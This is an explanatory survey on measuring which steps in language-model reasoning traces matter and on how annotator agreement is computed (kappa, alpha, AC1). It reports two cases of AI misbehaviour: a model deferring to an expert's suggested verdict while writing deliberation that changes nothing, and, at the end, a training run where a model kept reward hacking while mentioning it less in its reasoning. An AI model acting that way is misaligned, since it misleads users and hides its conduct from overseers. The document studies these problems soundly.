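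That last point is a fair defence if the question is whether a trace explains how the model produced its text, but a much weaker one if the question is whether people understand the trace as an argument. A reader can follow every line of a published proof without being able to predict how the next sentence would have changed if the mathematician had left out an earlier one. The experiment is good evidence against using readers' intuitions to map the direct links between sentences, but it gives little reason to doubt an annotator who marks 9 × 6 = 56 as false.

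### Reasoning text as the model's working state

Later in 2025, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues tried to explain in *State over Tokens* why a trace can help a model reach the right answer without describing how it got there. They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets the person can add one word to the board. The words have to carry all the progress made so far, but they need not record every calculation, and the person might use abbreviations that an observer would misread. A language model is in a similar position, because its next token depends only on the problem and the text so far.

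The paper illustrates both gaps with a program that produces the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program needs the earlier numbers to calculate 42, but the list does not show the formula. A variant could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. It would work just as well, but its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. By analogy, a model's sentence about reconsidering an approach might serve some purpose other than reconsidering.

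The argument shows that text can work this way, but not that it usually does. The paper also raises the possibility that training on huge amounts of ordinary language biases models towards using words in roughly their ordinary sense. The experiments on Qwen3-4B fit that suggestion, since changing a stated fact usually changed the answer as the fact's ordinary meaning implied. The paper leaves open whether one text can be both an efficient working state and a faithful explanation.

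In a plain-language version of *State over Tokens*, the same researchers add that a trace can still support trust in an answer if a reader checks each step and finds that the logic holds. The trust then rests on the checking, whether or not the model actually followed those steps. Annotators do this checking when they look for errors.

### Influence as a change in the chance of an answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define influence without deleting anything. They ask how much a step changed the chance that the model would end with a particular answer. The measure comes from reinforcement learning, where it is known as the advantage of an action:

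A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

Here *s* is the problem plus the trace so far, and *a* is the next step. V is the chance of reaching the answer from *s*, averaged over everything the model might write next. Q is the chance of reaching it after the model has written *a*. For most of their analysis, the team took "the answer" to be the model's original answer, correct or not.

In one example, a model solving a competition geometry problem suspected an error in the problem setup and decided to check again, which had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it suspected an error in the coordinates of point A. That step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%. The two sentences look much the same, and an annotator would very likely label both as self-checking.

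To estimate these chances, the team ran the model 50 times from the start of every step and counted how often it reached the answer. With 50 runs at each point, comparing two neighbouring points can reliably detect only changes of about 28 percentage points or more. Detecting a change of 10 points would take about 392 runs at each point. The team therefore assumed that the chance stays level for a stretch of steps and then jumps, which let them pool the runs on either side of a jump. They labelled a step consequential if they could trace the jump to that single step and it was at least 95% probable that the jump exceeded 10 points.

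Consequential steps were rare. On the main test problems, they made up 1.8% of the steps written by the small model Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off, and about 0.5% with it on, when the model writes hundreds of steps. This is partly because the definition is strict. About a quarter of the jumps that were large enough received no label because they could have belonged to more than one step. The method is also poorly suited to influence that builds up gradually over many steps. But even a somewhat looser rule would leave most steps without a label.

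Fewer responses contained a consequential step when the problems were easier. One of the easy sets was GSM8K, the collection of school arithmetic from which Levy and colleagues took their problems. When Qwen3-1.7B solved a GSM8K problem correctly in thinking mode, it very often did so without a single consequential step, because it was almost certain to get the answer anyway. So by this other definition, there was probably very little influence for people to find in the human experiment.

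A model can also write what looks like deliberation when its answer is already settled. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 online posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. They chose posts where the online community had clearly judged the poster to be in the wrong. When the prompt didn't suggest an answer, 58% of the responses contained a consequential step. When the team added a sentence in which an expert took the poster's side, the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time, and only 15% of the responses contained a consequential step. In one of these responses, the model weighed the arguments back and forth at length, although its final answer was nearly certain from the start.

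### Can a judge find the consequential steps?

The team next used language models, not people, as judges to test whether the text shows which steps are consequential. They gave each judge the problem, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and asked it to estimate how much that step had changed the chance of the final answer. They then scored how well each judge's ratings ranked consequential steps above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.02, the share of steps that are consequential.

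A judge cannot be expected to reach 1, because the reference labels are estimates. Suppose a step really raises the chance of an answer from 50% to 60%. With 50 runs before the step and 50 after it, the answer would be no more common after the step nearly one time in five. Pooling reduces this noise but does not remove it, so even a judge that knew the true effect of every step would sometimes lose marks for a correct judgement.

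A noise ceiling estimates the highest score a judge could get, given the noise in the labels. Du and colleagues split the runs at each point into two halves of 25. They used one half to label the consequential steps and the other to estimate each step's effect. Ranking the steps by these estimates scored about 0.6 against the labels. A judge that knew the true effects would avoid the noise in the estimates, so the real ceiling is probably higher.

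The best judge without special training, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065 on the main test problems, about a ninth of the ceiling. Training helped, but much more for responses that ended in a wrong answer:

| | Wrong final answer | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained for the task | 0.28 to 0.30 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51 to 0.64 |

The gap between the columns may arise partly because the influential step was easier to find when the small model went wrong. It was often the step that stated the answer, and a trained model can learn to pick that step. The gap also depends on how influence is measured. When the team measured movement towards the correct answer instead of towards the answer the model gave, the trained models did worse overall, but relative to chance they did at least as well on correct responses as on wrong ones.

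Du and colleagues conclude that the text reveals only part of what makes a step important. Their results support this for the judges they tested, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters and was far from the strongest model available in 2026. Untrained judges improved with size, so a stronger one might find more, but trained judges hardly improved, which suggests that it might not. These results don't measure how well people would do. A human reader might notice things that these models missed or be misled in different ways.

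*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) shows what can happen when researchers overlook the noise in a reference label. The step that LLM judges chose as most important differed from the step identified in an experiment on the agent 97.1% of the time. This is weak evidence against the judges, because the experimental effects did not survive a correction for the number of steps tested. The judges were choosing from about twenty steps, so a random choice would miss any given step about 95% of the time. A disagreement rate of 97.1% is therefore about what an uninformative reference label would produce, even with excellent judges.

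### How the definitions disagree

A step can be necessary for the right answer and still have almost no advantage. Suppose a model writes a correct calculation 95% of the time at some point in a trace. After the correct calculation it always reaches the right answer, and after anything else it does so 60% of the time. Then:

- V = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.98
- A = 1 − 0.98 = 0.02

The calculation's advantage is two points, far below the 10 needed for a step to count as consequential. But it adds 40 points compared with what would have happened if the model had written something else. Du and colleagues prove that this effect equals the advantage divided by the probability of writing something else, here 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.40. They consider the low advantage correct, because the model was going to write the step anyway and its appearance doesn't change what to expect.

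Deletion and advantage can disagree in both directions. "Okay, let's see" influenced a later sentence about the glasses, but it is very unlikely to have changed the model's chance of answering $64. Correcting the sign error in the geometry problem had a large advantage, but deleting the correction may leave every later step unchanged if the next few lines repeat the corrected coordinate.

Researchers have proposed other definitions as well. For *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), they cut the trace short, add a cue that makes the model answer at once, and test whether a step affects that early answer. Steps with a real effect are "true thinking" and the rest "decorative". The main definitions compare as follows:

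| Source | What the researchers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | Delete one step and keep the others | Whether a later step changes in meaning |
| Du and colleagues | Rerun the model from just before and just after the step | The change in the chance of one answer |
| Bogdan and colleagues | Rerun from the step, keeping reruns in which it has a different meaning | The change in the spread of final answers |
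| *Thought Branches* | Keep the step's content out of the whole trace | The change in the spread of final answers |
| *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* | Test the step's effect with an early answer | Whether the early answer matches the final one |

Two careful annotators who mark "the steps that influenced the answer" could therefore give different labels and each be right by a different definition.

### The missing replication

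No one appears to have published a repeat of the deletion experiment with new human readers. The closest work is *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which includes a study where people see a question and the model's answer, then predict how the model will answer a related follow-up question, with and without its explanation. Participants are told to predict the model's answer rather than give their own. This tests whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do, which is arguably closer to what most users need. It does not test whether they can tell which step led to which.

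The finding that people barely beat guessing therefore rests on one set of 50 easy arithmetic questions. A useful repeat would include problems the models sometimes get wrong, run each model many times to distinguish large effects from near-ties, and score steps that carry facts separately from phrases such as "Okay, let's see". Until then, a project that needs labels for which steps influenced the model is better off experimenting on the model than asking people to read the trace and vote.

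## How agreement between annotators is measured

Most projects that label reasoning traces report how often their annotators agreed, but they measure agreement in different ways. Dekoninck and colleagues report 90.4% agreement among their judges, which is a plain percentage, whereas Schmitt and colleagues report a kappa of 0.40 for their graders, which corrects for chance agreement. Statisticians still disagree about how to make that correction. The choice matters a great deal for traces because most steps are correct, so the same labels can score 0.91 on one coefficient and below zero on another.

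### Subtracting chance

Raw agreement, the percentage of items to which annotators give the same label, is partly due to chance. Two annotators who guess evenly between "correct" and "wrong" will agree on half the steps on average, or on an eighth if they guess evenly among eight roles. Chance agreement is also higher when one label is very common. Artstein and Poesio point out that two annotators who each pick one of two labels 95% of the time, at random, will agree on 90.5% of items (0.95² + 0.05²).

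Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two annotators label the same items:

κ = (*P* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

Kappa is (*P* − *C*) / (1 − *C*), where *P* is the raw agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. Raw agreement in the grading data of Schmitt and colleagues was 56.2%. The published figures imply a *C* of about 0.27, and kappa is (0.562 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.40.

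Cohen estimated *C* from how often each annotator uses each label. If one annotator marks 90% of steps correct and the other 80%, they would both say "correct" by chance on 72% of steps (0.9 × 0.8) and both say "wrong" on 2% (0.1 × 0.2), so *C* is 0.74.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two annotators. For each item, it takes the share of annotator pairs who agree, which is one third when three people split two to one. It estimates chance agreement from the overall proportion of each label, pooled across all annotators. Despite its name, it extends an older coefficient called Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi usually give similar results. In one of Artstein and Poesio's examples, with 70% raw agreement, they are 0.348 and 0.341.

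The difference matters more in principle. Pooled proportions give a strict annotator and a lenient one a lower agreement score, whereas Cohen's kappa treats some of their mismatch as chance. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling when researchers want to know whether other people using the same codebook would produce the same labels, which is usually the case when two people label a sample and one person labels the rest.

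Krippendorff's alpha also uses pooled proportions, but works with disagreement:

α = 1 − *D* / *E*

*D* is the observed disagreement, and *E* is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the items. For ordinary categories, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. Alpha has the advantage of allowing missing labels and letting some disagreements count more than others, so that grades of 0 and 4 disagree more than grades of 3 and 4. However, the researcher has to choose how much each disagreement counts, and different choices give different alphas for the same labels.

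Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, starts from a different idea of chance. He supposes that annotators know the right label for most items and guess on the rest, so lucky agreement can only occur where at least one of them guesses. Nobody can observe the guessing directly. Gwet therefore estimates it from how evenly the labels are spread, taking an even split as a sign of much guessing and a lopsided one as a sign of little. For two labels, if *p* is the pooled share of "correct", he estimates the rate of guessing as 4*p*(1 − *p*). A guess produces agreement half the time, which gives:

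*C* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

His coefficient, AC1, puts this *C* into the same formula as kappa.

| Measure | What goes in | What counts as chance | When researchers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Labels from two annotators | Nothing | As a first check, or beside a coefficient |
| Cohen's kappa | Labels from two annotators on the same items | Matches expected from each annotator's own label proportions | To compare two particular people, or a person and an LLM judge |
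| Fleiss' kappa | The same number of labels for every item, from two or more annotators | Matches expected from the pooled proportions | For panels |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of labels per item, with gaps | Disagreement expected from the pooled proportions | For panels with missing labels, ordered grades or sets of labels |
| Gwet's AC1 | Labels from two or more annotators | Matches expected from guessing, which Gwet estimates from the spread of labels | For very lopsided labels |

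### The same 92% twice

Suppose two annotators mark each of 100 steps as correct or wrong. In one collection of traces nearly all the steps are correct, and in another about half are wrong.

| | Few wrong steps | Many wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "correct" | 92 | 46 |
| Only the first says "wrong" | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second says "wrong" | 4 | 4 |
| Both say "wrong" | 0 | 46 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
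| Cohen's kappa | −0.04 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.04 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

In the first collection each annotator marks 96% of steps correct, so for kappa:

- *C* = 0.96² + 0.04² = 0.9232
- κ = (0.92 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232) = −0.04

Gwet's formula turns the same proportions into a much smaller chance term:

- *C* = 2 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.0768
- AC1 = (0.92 − 0.0768) / (1 − 0.0768) = 0.91

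In the second collection both methods give *C* = 0.5, and the coefficients coincide at 0.84.

Raw agreement does not reflect a large difference between these collections. In the first, the annotators marked eight steps as wrong in total, with no overlap, whereas in the second they agreed that 46 steps were wrong.

Reasoning traces tend to resemble the first collection. Capable models get most steps right, and if annotators mark only the first error, each trace has at most one positive label. In a trace of 144 sentences, the average for Bogdan and colleagues, one label is under 1% of the steps.

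### Which coefficient is right?

Gwet's example resembles the first collection. Two raters check 125 people for a trait. They both find it in 118 people and disagree about the other seven. They agree on 94.4%, yet Scott's pi is −0.03. Gwet regards such results as a defect in the coefficient. He shows that if raters are equally good at recognising a trait and its absence, their raw agreement stays the same however common the trait is, while kappa falls to zero as the trait becomes very rare or nearly universal. Xie (2013) also argues that AC1 is the better choice, using the case of two raters and two labels.

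Kappa can be much lower when wrong steps are rare, even if the annotators are just as accurate. Suppose two annotators each judge 96% of correct steps and 96% of wrong steps accurately, and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa would be 0.85 if half the steps were wrong, 0.46 if 4% were wrong, and 0.18 if 1% were wrong. So a low kappa doesn't show that the annotators are careless, and a difference in kappa between an easy dataset and a hard one doesn't show which annotators are more accurate.

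Artstein and Poesio accept the arithmetic but defend the low kappa. They argue that reliable annotators must be able to tell the categories apart, and that when nearly every item belongs to one category, annotators can agree often without doing so. They show that when a label is rare, kappa is roughly the share of items given that label by one annotator that the other annotator also gave it. In the collection with few wrong steps, that share is zero.

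The low kappas in the 96% example also reflect a real problem with the labels. About 80% of those annotators' "wrong" labels would be mistaken if 1% of steps were wrong, and half would be if 4% were. This matters to a team that wants to train a model on the labels, even if it is satisfied with its annotators.

AC1 can be high even when annotators label at random, which is a particular problem for traces. If two annotators read nothing and each marked a random 4% of steps as wrong, they would agree on about 92% of steps and their kappa would be about 0, but their AC1 would be 0.92. The formula counts lopsided labels as evidence that the annotators knew what they were doing, but an annotator who approves nearly everything to finish early also produces lopsided labels. Gwet's derivation also assumes that any label an annotator did not guess is correct, which rules out two people confidently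 making the same mistake.

Artstein and Poesio have the stronger case for finding errors, because the rare label is the one that matters. AC1 shows how often annotators agree on a typical step, but raw agreement shows this more simply. It is best to publish all four counts, as in the table of 100 steps, so that readers can calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

### Skewed labels in published trace data

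In *Long Listening Thoughts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) built training traces for models that answer questions about sound recordings. For the human check, twelve graduate students listened to the recordings and judged 96 pairs, each made up of a short trace and a longer continuation that reconsiders it. In half of the pairs, the short trace was deliberately wrong. Two students judged each pair independently.

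The table gives their published agreement and kappa. The last column is approximate because it applies Gwet's formula to the label shares they report.

| Question about the item | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the trace cite a written description of the audio? | 97% | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Is the reasoning valid? | 94% | −0.03 | 0.94 |
| Did the continuation correct the error? | 88% | −0.06 | 0.86 |
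| Can one answer the question from the audio? | 85% | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Does the trace mention sounds that aren't there? | 79% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Is the deliberate error a believable one? | 66% | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| Which of the two traces is better? | 50% | −0.09 | 0.08 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the near-zero kappas in the first three rows to the skew, and rely on raw agreement for those questions. Annotators did call the reasoning valid in at least 95% of the judgements for each kind of trace. But the published figures also imply that whenever one annotator reported invalid reasoning, a borrowed description or a failed correction, the other did not. If two annotators disagree on 6% of traces and never both reject the same one, kappa is −0.03, as reported. The other two rows fit the same pattern.

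Nearly all the traces may be good and the complaints may be slips, in which case the high raw agreement is reassuring. Or the traces may have faults that annotators notice only occasionally. The team can't tell which is true from the labels alone. Mixing in some traces with planted faults would help, because the team could then see whether both annotators noticed them.

The question about imaginary sounds is more informative, because annotators used both answers. Both annotators reported an imaginary sound in 5% of traces, and at least one did in 26%. So when one annotator reported an imaginary sound, the other agreed only about a third of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that most of these disagreements were borderline cases, which is plausible, although some may be sounds that one annotator failed to check. In the last row, the answers were fairly evenly split, so the choice of coefficient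 makes little difference. The annotators agreed about half the time, roughly as often as they would by chance.

A chance-corrected coefficient can still be high when one category is rare, if annotators can recognise that category. Lee and colleagues asked annotators to judge 122,630 pairs of steps in reasoning traces, marking which steps were linked and how. Each step in their graphs has between one and two incoming links on average, so probably only 2% or 3% of the pairs had a link. Two people drawing links at random at that rate would agree on about 95% of pairs but have an alpha of 0. The actual alpha was 0.92, so the annotators must have found mostly the same links.

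That result needs some caution, partly because the annotators were four of the paper's authors. Artstein and Poesio warn that long-term collaborators may agree because they know the research well, not because the written instructions are clear. The link score is also not independent of the score for labelling each step's role, which was 0.89. The correct link often depends on the earlier step's role, so disagreement about a role tends to lead to disagreement about a link.

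### When the items are steps

The usual formulas for a coefficient's margin of error treat every item as a separate observation, but the steps of one trace are connected. Under the rule that Fan and colleagues adopted, a step that depends on an earlier error also counts as wrong. Suppose one annotator sees an error at step 8 of a 20-step trace, the other overlooks it, and every later step depends on it. They will disagree on 13 steps because of a single judgement. If both had seen the error, that judgement would have made them agree on all 13.

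A hundred steps from a few traces therefore provide less evidence than a hundred steps from a hundred traces. If the steps come from ten traces of ten steps each, and the correlation between steps in the same trace is 0.3, they provide about as much evidence as 27 independent steps (100 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)).

Annotators may also divide a trace differently. For example, one might keep a sentence whole that Lee and colleagues would split. None of the coefficients in the table of measures can compare labels for units that don't match, so most teams set the steps in advance. The agreement figure then doesn't measure whether annotators would divide the trace the same way. One variant of alpha measures this by comparing where annotators place the boundaries.

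Even when the steps are fixed, their size affects raw agreement. If someone split each of the 92 jointly approved steps in the earlier example into two, raw agreement would rise from 92% to 96% without any annotator changing their mind about an error.

A label for the first error is a position in the trace rather than a yes or a no. Converting it to step labels, with the chosen step marked "wrong" and all the others "correct", can inflate some measures of agreement. Suppose two annotators each pick a different step in every 20-step trace. After the conversion they agree on 18 of 20 steps, or 90%, and their AC1 is 0.89, although they never chose the same step. Their kappa is −0.05, which means their agreement is slightly below chance.

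Agreement on whether a trace contains an error is better measured separately from agreement on where the error is. For the second, a team can take only the traces where both annotators found an error and report how often they chose the same step. It can also report how far apart their choices were, since choosing steps 7 and 8 is a much smaller disagreement than choosing steps 7 and 19. A single distance measure for both judgements would be hard to justify, because "no error" is not any particular number of steps away from step 7.

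### Several labels for one step

A step can do two things at once, so some codebooks allow more than one label per step. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used such a codebook in *MR-ALIGN*, which presents a method for training models to reason more accurately about facts. Two PhD students labelled 775 steps from 100 traces, giving each step one or two of 15 labels, such as retrieval, comparison or self-verification.

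Under the strict rule, two annotators agree only if they choose exactly the same set of labels. They did so on 51.3% of steps, with a kappa of 0.51. The lenient rule requires only that one annotator's set contain the other's. Under this rule, agreement on the same labels rises to 83.4%, with a kappa of 0.83.

The lenient rule is reasonable up to a point. One of the students tended to give only the main label, and "retrieval" hardly contradicts "retrieval and comparison". But the rule has the odd consequence that "retrieval" matches both "retrieval and comparison" and "retrieval and evaluation", while those two don't match each other even though they share a label.

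The correction for chance also looks too small. A looser rule makes lucky matches more likely, so kappa should subtract more, but the published figures imply a chance agreement of only about 1% under either rule. In the training data, which LLMs labelled, about a quarter of all labels were "retrieval". If the students used the labels in similar proportions, two random single labels would match about 13% of the time, and a single label would fall within a random pair even more often. Correcting for chance agreement of 13% to 25% would give a lenient kappa between 0.78 and 0.81, so the human result would change fairly little.

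The same problem is more serious in Wang and colleagues' comparison of LLM annotators, which merged the 15 labels into four broad groups. The lenient kappa between their pipeline and one of the models was 0.97. The implied chance agreement is 27% under both rules, even though two of the four groups account for 85% of the labels and lenient matches must be very easy to get by chance.

Wang and colleagues respond to such doubts by explaining that they use the labels to estimate how often one kind of step follows another, and that estimates from different LLM annotators differed by only 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points on average. This agreement is weaker than it sounds because, with 15 kinds of step, the average probability is only about 6.7%. Still, they are right to check the quantity they need. For other uses, alpha with partial credit for overlapping sets is a sensible compromise between the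 strict and lenient rules, if the team sets the amount of credit before looking at the results.

### Agreement can vary along a trace

A single coefficient can also hide large differences between easy and hard steps. In *BrainTRACE*, Lan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested models on series of brain scans and divided each patient's case into six questions, from locating the main abnormality to summing up the whole case. Two neuroradiologists graded the models' answers from 1 to 5 for ten cases, or 60 steps. The team measured agreement with a weighted kappa whose penalty grows with the square of the gap between grades, so the penalty for grades of 1 and 5 is 16 times that for grades of 1 and 2.

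The overall weighted kappa was 0.82, and the values for individual steps ranged from 0.31 to 0.94. Each step's value is based on only ten answers, so the table includes a rough 95% interval, calculated as if kappa were an ordinary correlation.

| Step | Weighted kappa | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the main abnormality | 0.86 | 0.50 to 0.97 |
| Early change between scans | 0.79 | 0.32 to 0.95 |
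| Describing that change | 0.94 | 0.76 to 0.99 |
| Course of the disease | 0.75 | 0.23 to 0.94 |
| Latest status | 0.65 | 0.03 to 0.91 |
| Final summary | 0.31 | −0.40 to 0.79 |

Lan and colleagues explain the low figure for the final summary by its greater ambiguity, since graders must weigh the whole case. That may be right, as experts could easily agree less about a synthesis than about the position of a lesion. But the models almost never passed this step. If nearly all the answers earned low grades, the grades varied little, and even small differences between graders would lower the weighted kappa. The raw grades would show which explanation is better. Chance could easily produce the differences among the middle steps. All these figures describe agreement after one reviewer had rescored the answers under a finalised rubric, so they may be higher than a first attempt would give.

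The same study shows that an agreement coefficient doesn't show the direction of a disagreement. The reviewers and an LLM judge also marked which answers contained a critical error, and the judge's kappa was 0.48 with one reviewer and 0.55 with the other. The published rates imply that the reviewers marked 31 and 28 of the 60 answers, while the judge marked only 15, all of which both reviewers had marked too. The judge therefore missed about half of the critical errors that the reviewers marked, and marked no others, which someone trying to fix it would need to know.

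### What counts as good agreement

Researchers often translate a coefficient into words with bands that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a text on medical statistics, prints them beside a slightly different set by Altman:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | – |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
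| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect | Very good |

These bands are conventions. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* calls them "only a guide", and Artstein and Poesio, after reviewing a decade of practice, call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". Krippendorff's standards are stricter. Researchers who follow him have long treated 0.8 as good and 0.67 as enough for tentative conclusions, and he later described even 0.8 as a low standard. A kappa of 0.7, which these bands label "substantial", is therefore enough only for tentative conclusions by the stricter standards. In the example of 100 steps, 92% agreement is "poor" in one collection and "almost perfect" in the other.

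Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, argue that fixed bands suit an older kind of project, in which two trained students labelled a balanced set of texts. In work on judging whether online comments are toxic, for instance, coefficients usually lie between 0.2 and 0.4. Wong and colleagues don't conclude that researchers should go back to raw agreement, which they consider misguided. They suggest having a second panel label the same items and comparing the panels:

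similarity = κ between the panels / √(κ within panel 1 × κ within panel 2)

Suppose the kappas within two panels are 0.4 and 0.5, and the kappa between people from different panels is 0.4. The similarity between the panels is then 0.4 / √(0.4 × 0.5), or about 0.89. The individuals disagree a lot, but the panels as a whole see nearly the same differences between items. For trace labels, this measure would distinguish noisy annotators from panels that read the codebook differently, but it would require a second round of labelling.

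Whatever standard a project uses, it needs a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data. Researchers sometimes report only that kappa is significantly above zero, which Cohen called trivial because trained annotators should do far better than chance. A confidence interval is more useful because it shows how low the true value might be. For the collection with many wrong steps, a kappa of 0.84 from 100 independent steps has a 95% interval of about 0.73 to 0.95. If the 100 steps came from ten traces and gave only as much information as 27 independent steps, the interval would run from about 0.64 to the maximum of 1.

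*Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* shows that the variance formula for Fleiss' kappa in widely used programs, including SPSS, is invalid for calculating confidence intervals. Gwet had already pointed out in 2008 that the earlier formulas assume that raters' labels are unrelated to each other, whereas annotation projects aim for agreement. A safer method is to draw whole traces at random from the sample, with repeats, recalculate the coefficient each time and see how much it varies. Drawing whole traces keeps connected steps together.

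This method fails for the collection in which the annotators never marked the same step as wrong. Redrawing cannot produce a joint "wrong" label that isn't in the data, so the interval looks far too narrow. Finding no joint "wrong" labels in 100 steps is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. With three such labels and the same 92% agreement, kappa would have been 0.39 instead of −0.04.

Measuring agreement on a rare label more precisely in ordinary traces requires more labelled steps. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff recommends a sample large enough for each category to produce at least five agreements by chance. For two equally common labels, 20 steps are enough (5 / 0.5²). A label that applies to 4% of steps needs 3,125 (5 / 0.04²), about four times as many as Wang's students labelled. Another option, which takes less labelling, is to choose more traces that end in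 a wrong answer, where errors are more common. The coefficient will be more precise, but it will describe those traces rather than ordinary ones.

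## What high agreement shows and what it does not

If two annotators give different labels to a step that has one right label, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement therefore limits how accurate they can be. Let *A* be the share of items on which they agree. At best they are both right on all of those items, and one of them is right on each of the others, so:

mean accuracy ≤ *A* + (1 − *A*) / 2 = (1 + *A*) / 2

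This limit holds no matter how the annotators make their mistakes. In Schmitt and colleagues' grading data, for example, two graders gave the same grade in 56.2% of comparisons. If each proof has exactly one correct grade, the graders gave the correct grade at most 78% of the time on average.

High agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because annotators can agree on every item and be wrong every time. With two annotators and two labels, one annotator must be right whenever they disagree, so their mean accuracy is at least (1 − *A*) / 2, where *A* is the agreement rate. This minimum falls as agreement rises. At 82% agreement, mean accuracy could be anywhere from 9% to 91%, and at 100% agreement it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

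More assumptions narrow the range. If both annotators choose between two labels with the same accuracy *p* and make independent mistakes, then *A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)², as in the estimate for the proof judges of Dekoninck and colleagues. At 82% agreement, this has two solutions:

- *p* = 0.9, since 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82
- *p* = 0.1, since 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82

Both solutions fit the agreement figure equally well, so choosing between them depends on what we know about people and the task. For annotators checking multiplications, the first solution is almost certainly right. The second would occur if two annotators had misread the codebook and swapped the labels.

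*Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement* (Uebersax, 1989) describes statistical models for inferring the accuracy of yes-or-no ratings from agreement data. The models give either a direct estimate of accuracy or only an upper limit, depending on how raters reach their decisions.

Psychologists use a similar limit for numerical scores. In 1904 Charles Spearman published a formula for how random errors weaken the correlation between two measurements, which Wong and colleagues adapted for their comparison of panels. If *r* is the observed correlation between annotators' scores and the reference scores, and ρ is what it would be without random errors, then:

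*r* = ρ × √(reliability of the annotators × reliability of the reference)

Because ρ cannot exceed 1, *r* cannot exceed the square root of the annotators' reliability, even with a perfect reference. A reliability of 0.49 limits the correlation to 0.70. If the reference comes from experts whose own reliability is 0.64, the limit falls to 0.56. The formula assumes that the annotators' errors are unrelated to the experts' errors, so the correlation can exceed the limit when both groups make the same mistakes. Correlation also ignores a constant bias. Graders who score every trace one point too high could get every grade wrong and still correlate perfectly with the reference.

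Averaging more labels makes a measurement more reliable, but doesn't change what is being measured. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) illustrates this with a bathroom scale. Weighing yourself several times gives a steadier figure for your weight, but that figure is still a poor measure of your height. Similarly, a larger panel can give a steadier measure of which steps look important to readers, whether or not the model relied on them.

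### The case for agreement

If two trained annotators cannot agree on labels, other researchers cannot reproduce them. If a second team relabels the traces and a model's score changes, the team won't know whether the model or the labels caused the change. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, argue that reproducible results let teams trust and build on each other's work. A single expert may label every step correctly, but nobody could tell how much the labels depended on that expert's judgement.

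Agreement is also good evidence that a label is right if annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose two annotators are each 80% accurate. If there are only two labels to choose from, they are both right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, so a label they agree on is right 94% of the time (64 / 68). If there are eight labels, such as the step roles in the codebook of Bogdan and colleagues, and mistakes spread evenly over the seven wrong ones, two mistaken annotators will rarely choose the same label, so an agreed label is right about 99% of the time. In practice, mistakes tend to fall on one or two tempting labels, so the real figure will be lower.

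Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence that a result is correct when the methods differ more. Unofficial Google Data Science gives the example of physicists measuring the speed of light both from the motion of one of Jupiter's moons and with lasers. Very few mistakes would give the same wrong value both times. Two annotators who read the same trace with the same codebook have far more opportunities to make the same mistake.

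### Other reasons why annotators agree

Annotators may agree because they respond to the same word without examining the step. A step that begins with "Wait" looks like a check, and two annotators in a hurry may both label it as one, even if the model then repeats itself.

High agreement can come from the instructions annotators share. If annotators followed a codebook rule to label every step that begins with "Wait" as a check, they would agree almost perfectly, but their labels would record little more than the presence of that word. Wong and colleagues recommend comparing agreement within a panel to agreement among trusted annotators, and they suspect collusion or oversimplified guidelines if the panel's agreement is much higher.

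The same people can agree well on one question and badly on another. Wong's team asked annotators which emotions they saw in videos of faces. In Mexico City, kappa was 0.60 for love and 0.12 for awe. A project can therefore raise its agreement figure by dropping difficult questions or choosing easy traces, without making its annotators any more accurate.

*Skewed labels.* When nearly every step is correct, annotators who approve everything will agree nearly all the time.

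Annotators will also agree if the trace leaves out what they need to know. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example involving reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. In one small training run, the model's written reasoning affected its reward. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while hacking-related features of its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

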